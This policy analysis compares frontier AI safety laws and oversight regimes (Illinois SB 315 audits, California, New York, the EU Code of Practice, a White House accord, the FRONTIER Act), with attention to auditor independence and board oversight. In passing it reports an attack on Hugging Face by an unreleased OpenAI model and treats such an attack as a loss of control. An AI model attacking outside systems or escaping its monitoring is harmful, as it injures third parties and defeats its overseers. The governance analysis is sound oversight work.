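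The laws also differ in how they treat employees who raise concerns. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's protection covers reports to the authorities and to people in the company who can investigate or fix the problem, but not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, which were part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

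### What the Illinois auditor checks

In California and New York, developers write their own frameworks, and neither state requires routine checks on whether they follow them. Akerman, another law firm, argued before Illinois's bill became law that neither state had a clear way to verify compliance. Advocates had wanted audits in both laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither law kept the provision.

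Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes independence criteria for the auditor, including a ban on financial interests. The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and on publishing the report. A developer that redacts its public documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

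The audit could cover more of a company's internal practices than a release test does. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address the risks of using models internally and describe how the developer makes sure that staff follow it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

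Suppose a framework promises a hacking test before staff start using a new model, and a pause if the monitoring fails. An auditor could check whether the test was done before internal use began, then look for gaps in the monitoring records and ask what staff did about each one. This ordinary audit work might have uncovered OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue after a serious alert, if the framework had a rule about such alerts. But the auditor would be reviewing events up to a year old, and the developer could have released several more models in that time.

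Compliance also doesn't guarantee safety. If the hacking test was too easy, the company could run it on time, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

### What Europe adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission about the model and assess and reduce that risk. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code that month, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does.

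The Code specifies who is responsible inside a company in more detail than the American laws do. A signatory must assign someone, or a board committee, to oversee how it manages systemic risk. Particular managers must be responsible for the risks, and other staff must support and monitor their work. Someone must also assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the whole process is adequate, a role close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend. Everyone with these responsibilities needs enough money, staff and information. If OpenAI relies on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for oversight, the Commission could fairly ask about the committee's apparent lack of staff.

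Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is realistic, since few such evaluators exist, but it also gives developers little reason to help create more.

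Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. None of the three state laws includes a power to take a model off the market. But withdrawing a model in Europe would not stop the company from training the next one in California, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

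### Four layers and no regulator

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

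1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

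As written, the Accord is more demanding than Illinois law. The outside auditor must judge not only whether the company followed its own framework but also whether its controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Accord also explicitly covers training and makes a specific group of directors responsible for acting on bad news.

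However, each company chooses its auditor, its methods and presumably its own definition of independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four commitments mentions publishing the auditor's findings. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories were less categorical, accepting in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

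The Accord's effect is hard to determine because at least some signatories already had parts of the four layers in place or planned before they signed. OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the Accord, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised embedded evaluators earlier. Alphabet already had an independent risk committee.

A signatory that falsely said it had an independent auditor could still face a claim like California's against OpenAI, for misleading the public. This gives companies a reason to keep the promise, or at least to describe their practices carefully.

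### One bad audit at three companies

Suppose an Illinois auditor finds in 2028 that a developer released a model without finishing a test its framework required. The company owes the legal duty, so the managers who run the framework would be the first people responsible for correcting the failure. If they did nothing, the attorney general could sue. The company's ownership would determine who inside it could force those managers to act.

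At OpenAI, the SSC could require the test and further safeguards, and could hold back the next model until the company had dealt with the cause. Under the mission-only rule, the committee's members would have to ignore the cost to stockholders. If they did nothing, the OpenAI Foundation's board could replace the company's directors, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could then question whether the Foundation's directors had neglected the mission, using a published audit report as evidence.

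No committee at Anthropic is known to have the power to halt a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would deal with the finding, and the board's safety and risk committee would probably ask them about it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request the full report and, if the directors it elects seemed unconcerned, replace them. An audit might be especially useful to the trustees, who have little technical background in AI safety, because they could ask about a specific failure without having to judge the model themselves. Stockholders with a large enough stake could also cite the report in a suit over the directors' balancing duty.

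At Meta and xAI, the report would have the same problem as an internal audit, because it would go to a board that the founder can elect. The Illinois attorney general would be the first person to handle the report whose job doesn't depend on the founder.

The law probably makes the most difference at a founder-controlled company. Without it, skipping a promised test may be a business decision, which courts rarely second-guess. Once the law requires compliance with the framework, skipping the test also breaks the law, and corporate law generally doesn't protect directors who knowingly allow that. A director at Meta who had read the audit report would have a personal reason to press for a correction, even at the risk of losing their seat.

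The Illinois rule on whistleblower summaries could have a similar effect earlier in the year, because directors at all three companies would see the summaries each quarter. At OpenAI, the summaries should also reach Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, who receives everything the directors receive. A quarterly summary would have arrived too late to pass on some of the warnings before the July attack, but it wouldn't have depended on a manager deciding that the committee needed to know.

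### Who picks and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor. Even an auditor that owns no shares in the developer depends on it for fees, and a firm that earned half its income from one developer would hesitate to call it non-compliant. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said lawmakers there were considering how to prevent such conflicts in any audit law of their own. They also want to avoid expanding government, which makes it harder to have the state choose the auditors.

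Refusing payment only partly solves the problem, since an unpaid evaluator such as METR still depends on developers for access to their models. A strict ban on financial interests might cover free access and so exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators, while a loose one would let a commercial firm evaluate a developer to which it hoped to sell other services.

As one remedy, developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors. A developer could still object to an auditor with a real conflict, but couldn't look for a lenient one. A cheaper option is to let the developer choose its auditor but require it to keep the same one for several years and publicly explain any early change. That would at least make it harder to drop an auditor for a bad report.

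### Whether there are enough auditors

MultiState thinks the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. That may be enough for checking dates, records and approvals, which accountants and security auditors already do in other industries. It is much less likely to be enough for training people to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. METR, one of the most experienced organisations in the field, needed 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic.

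Such an audit also has no settled standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, said lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His members have an interest in cheap, predictable audits, but he is right that two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer if one looked only at documents and the other tested the monitoring. A law could reduce the difference by stating how deep the audit must go, for instance by requiring one of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

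California added two laws in September 2026 that are relevant to the supply of auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, which should make them easier to find, although being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. SB 813 grew out of the idea that the state should approve private bodies to do the detailed checking. In the version introduced in 2025, certification was voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection could create steady demand for auditors, but it would also attract companies that mainly wanted the certificate. The results would depend heavily on how strictly the state chose the certifiers.

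### Whether the law rewards weaker promises

Suppose one developer promises to stop all its agents if its monitoring fails for more than an hour, and another promises only "appropriate monitoring". Both have a two-hour failure and let their agents keep running. The first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second has probably complied. After a few such cases, lawyers at the first company would advise it to make its promises as vague as the second's.

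Audits strengthen this incentive because they make a broken promise more likely to be discovered. Before any state required an audit, OpenAI's legally binding framework was already narrower in several places than its older one. The duty to justify material changes publicly should discourage a company from weakening its framework later, but it doesn't fix a framework that was vague from the start.

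Still, these laws do not necessarily make developers less safe. A company can keep stricter internal rules alongside the enforceable document, as OpenAI says it does. Customers and insurers can compare published frameworks and ask why one is so much vaguer than another. Before these laws, a developer could break even its clearest promise without facing a specific penalty. The better remedy is for someone other than the developer to set minimum requirements. Europe's Code partly does this, and Congress has been considering it.

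### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. As introduced, the bill goes well beyond the state laws. A new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A developer could then no longer meet its legal duty with a framework that committed it to almost nothing.

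According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), obligations would increase with size:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also publish a framework and have an annual compliance audit.
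- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the government.

The spending test matters because a young company can train a very dangerous model before it earns much revenue. A developer with $60 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in spending would fall below the Illinois revenue threshold but would need an audit under the federal bill. The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if no one was injured, so developers would probably have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

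An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed its framework. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This could be more permissive than it sounds. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $2 billion. On a simple reading, the model would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $2 billion, even though the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited.

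The bill deals with conflicts of interest partly through licensing. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, but it can keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to record weaknesses in writing, though perhaps also to protect itself by recommending far more corrections than necessary. The developer would still choose its own IVO, so Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent.

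Unlike the auditors in Illinois, an IVO could start a process that stops a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act when a verifier finds gaps in a company's safeguards, before a catastrophe is imminent. This change is reasonable, because OpenAI's staff had several weeks of warnings before July that would hardly have looked like an imminent catastrophe.

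The most contested part is the effect on state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office identified SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this version targets. The federal audits would begin a year after enactment. If that version became law in July 2027, it could displace the Illinois audits due from January 2028, and developers would have until July 2028 to arrange a federal audit.

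Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective if, for example, one required deeper audits and the other more frequent ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her new version would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

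Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan's version, but Trump could still veto it. At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. On that timetable, the Illinois audits would begin before any such law.
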